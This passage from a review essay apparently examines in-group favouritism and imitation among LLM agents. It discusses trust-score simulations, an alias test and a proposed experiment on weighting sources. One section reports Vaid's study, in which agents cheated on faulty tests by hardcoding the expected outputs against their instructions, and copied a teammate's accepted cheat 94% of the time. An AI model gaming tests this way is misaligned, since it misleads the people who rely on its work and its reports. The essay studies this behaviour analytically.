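The program raised and lowered these trust scores by fixed rules, such as adding 0.15 on both sides after a compliment, so they aren't the agents' beliefs. After 500 turns, the average score was 0.014 to 0.100 higher within groups than between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was still growing, which could happen without the agents becoming more attached to their groups. In a simulation Lee ran without a language model, agents complimented their own group 10 percentage points more often throughout, and their trust gap reached 0.119 from the repetition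 alone.

Lee warns that ordinary audits would miss this bias. Llama agents complimented their own group 11.9 points more often than the other, but showing the labels changed the overall share of each action by at most 0.6 points, so an auditor who counted compliments without checking who received them would find almost no change.

Lee reports a bias that disappeared when the labels were hidden, and the standard audits that missed it were counts of actions. Chen cites Lee as earlier work that mistook favouritism without labels for a bias that standard audits miss, and presents the alias test as an answer to that work. This misdescribes Lee's finding, so the alias test doesn't challenge Lee's main result.

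A better reason for caution is that Lee's agents gave up nothing by giving a compliment, as in the sharing task that required no sacrifice. When Lee limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns, the trust gap shrank in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 for Qwen and from 0.014 to zero for OLMo. But the limit also removed many of the actions that build trust, so it wasn't a clean test of whether agents would give something up to favour their group.

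When labels were visible, the agents mentioned the groups in 7% to 31% of their written reasons, depending on the model, compared with at most about 1% when labels were hidden. Lee takes this as evidence that the agents actively used the categories, and it probably is. But an agent could mention a group out of loyalty, or because it was going along with the scenario or copying earlier members.

Lee's second study, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had them make a single allocation. Its title calls the resulting bias human-like. According to Chen, the agents gave up nothing by making the allocation and had never interacted with the recipients. The study can therefore show that a label affects a choice when agents have nothing to lose, but not whether the preference would persist if they had to give something up or after a history of contrary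 behaviour.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

Agents also copy one another when there are no rival groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the answer the faulty test expected whenever it received that test's input.

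Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, agents cheated 94% of the time if the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% of the time if it contained only honest work. In experiments with planted records, most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer marked the work instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw these cheats still cheated.

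The agents also copied a cheat slightly more often when it appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). This resembles Chen's finding that many models respond more to others' choices than to their own.

Vaid points out that imitation isn't the only possible reason agents cheat after seeing a teammate do it. A teammate's cheat shows that cheating is acceptable, but it also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Permission was often enough without an example. When the prompt stated only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Showing lone agents a working cheat that wasn't attributed to anyone had a smaller effect, raising the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

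The cheating spread in some networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But the cheating spread on only one of the experiment's two problems. On the other, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 submissions, even though Vaid had planted a cheater in every network. Whether cheating spreads may therefore depend as much on the task as on an agent's neighbours.

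The habit also seems to depend heavily on what remains in the context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. If the first agents had acquired a lasting identity as cheats, little of it carried over through their notes.

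Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Together with its low tendency to favour its own group, this suggests that some models' trained character limits what they imitate.

Vaid's agents all belonged to the same team, so the experiments don't show whether agents would copy an out-group member less readily. The experiments support the general claim that agents copy what they observe, but they can't show that this copying causes agents to discount outsiders.

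### Sharing points isn't believing

Chen measured how agents gave out points, but not what they believed about the recipients. An agent might split its points evenly between a Blue and a Green and still assume that the Blue is better at chemistry. It might also give everything to a generous Green whose answers it wouldn't trust.

The results of Soffer and colleagues are especially hard to explain as imitation, because the prompt contained no earlier behaviour to imitate. If the models were instead imitating people in their training text, who often distrust outsiders, they were not following a record in the context, and that kind of imitation is hard to distinguish from playing a character learned in training. Even in Chen's own task, a label without any history still produced more than 1 point of favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models once giving had a cost.

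*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 study of model-family labels, also attributes the effect on cooperation to the label shown in the prompt rather than the agent's true family. In its games, agents exchanged messages and succeeded or failed as a team, and the prompt sometimes gave them a false model family. The false labels separate the label's effect from that of a model's writing style, but not from the effect of beliefs about which family is more capable.

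#### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would vary the sources' group labels and their scripted accuracy records independently. A Blue agent would first see how a Blue source and a Green source had answered twenty earlier questions, along with the right answers. In some runs both sources would have been right 18 times, and in others one would have been right 18 times and the other only 10. The agent would then face a new question with two options, state its confidence, see one source's answer and state its confidence again. Other runs would omit the labels, the accuracy records or the agent's own group.

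If r is the source's past accuracy, the weight w that the agent gives it follows from

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + w × log(r / (1 − r)).

Suppose the agent starts at 50% and the source has been right 90% of the time, so r / (1 − r) is 9. If the agent moves to 90%, it has given the source full weight (w = 1). If it moves to 75%, it has multiplied its odds by 3 instead of 9, so w is 0.5. If w is 1 for Blues and 0.5 for Greens with the same record, the agent is discounting Greens for some reason other than their accuracy.

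In some runs, the agent should also see whether earlier Blues accepted or dismissed Green answers. This record gives the agent behaviour to imitate, whereas a record of who was right gives it evidence about reliability. The possible causes then lead to different predictions.

| What the agent sees | It plays a loyal Blue | It imitates other Blues | It treats the label as a clue to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
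| Labels and no history | Discounts Greens | Gives both equal weight | Discounts Greens |
| Equally accurate records | Still discounts Greens | Gives both equal weight | Gives both equal weight |
| Equally accurate records, and Blues dismissing Greens | Discounts Greens | Discounts Greens | Gives both equal weight |

Researchers have already built most of the parts needed to test whether the cause is identity or imitation. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tests trust and doubt with peers who are right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last, or the reverse. The quiz in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) varies how reliable an agent's peers are and how much the agent has come to trust them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives fictional informants controlled track records and keeps the claim the same while changing the source, so a model can't rely on what it knows about real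 sources.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a source's influence on a language model without asking the model how confident it was. They had the model judge which of two invented entities a set of records favoured, and told it how often another analyst had been right over twenty questions. They then added contrary records until the model changed its answer, once with the analyst silent and once after the analyst had given an opinion. The difference between the amounts of contrary evidence needed shows how much evidence the opinion was worth. This difference moved in the direction their Bayesian model predicted in 94.7% of 550 measurements. But they added group labels only in a later simulation with mathematical agents, whose bias they had programmed in, so they didn't test whether labels change how a language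 model uses the analyst's record.

The human study of political like-mindedness by Marks and colleagues did vary accuracy independently of group membership, and its participants misjudged the records they had seen. Models may largely ignore such records, as Zhou and colleagues found in *Epistemic Context Learning*. The experiment would therefore need a version without labels, to confirm that the agent gives more weight to a source that has been right 18 times than to one right 10 times. It would also need several wordings, since one change of style removed the history effect in gpt-4.1-mini.
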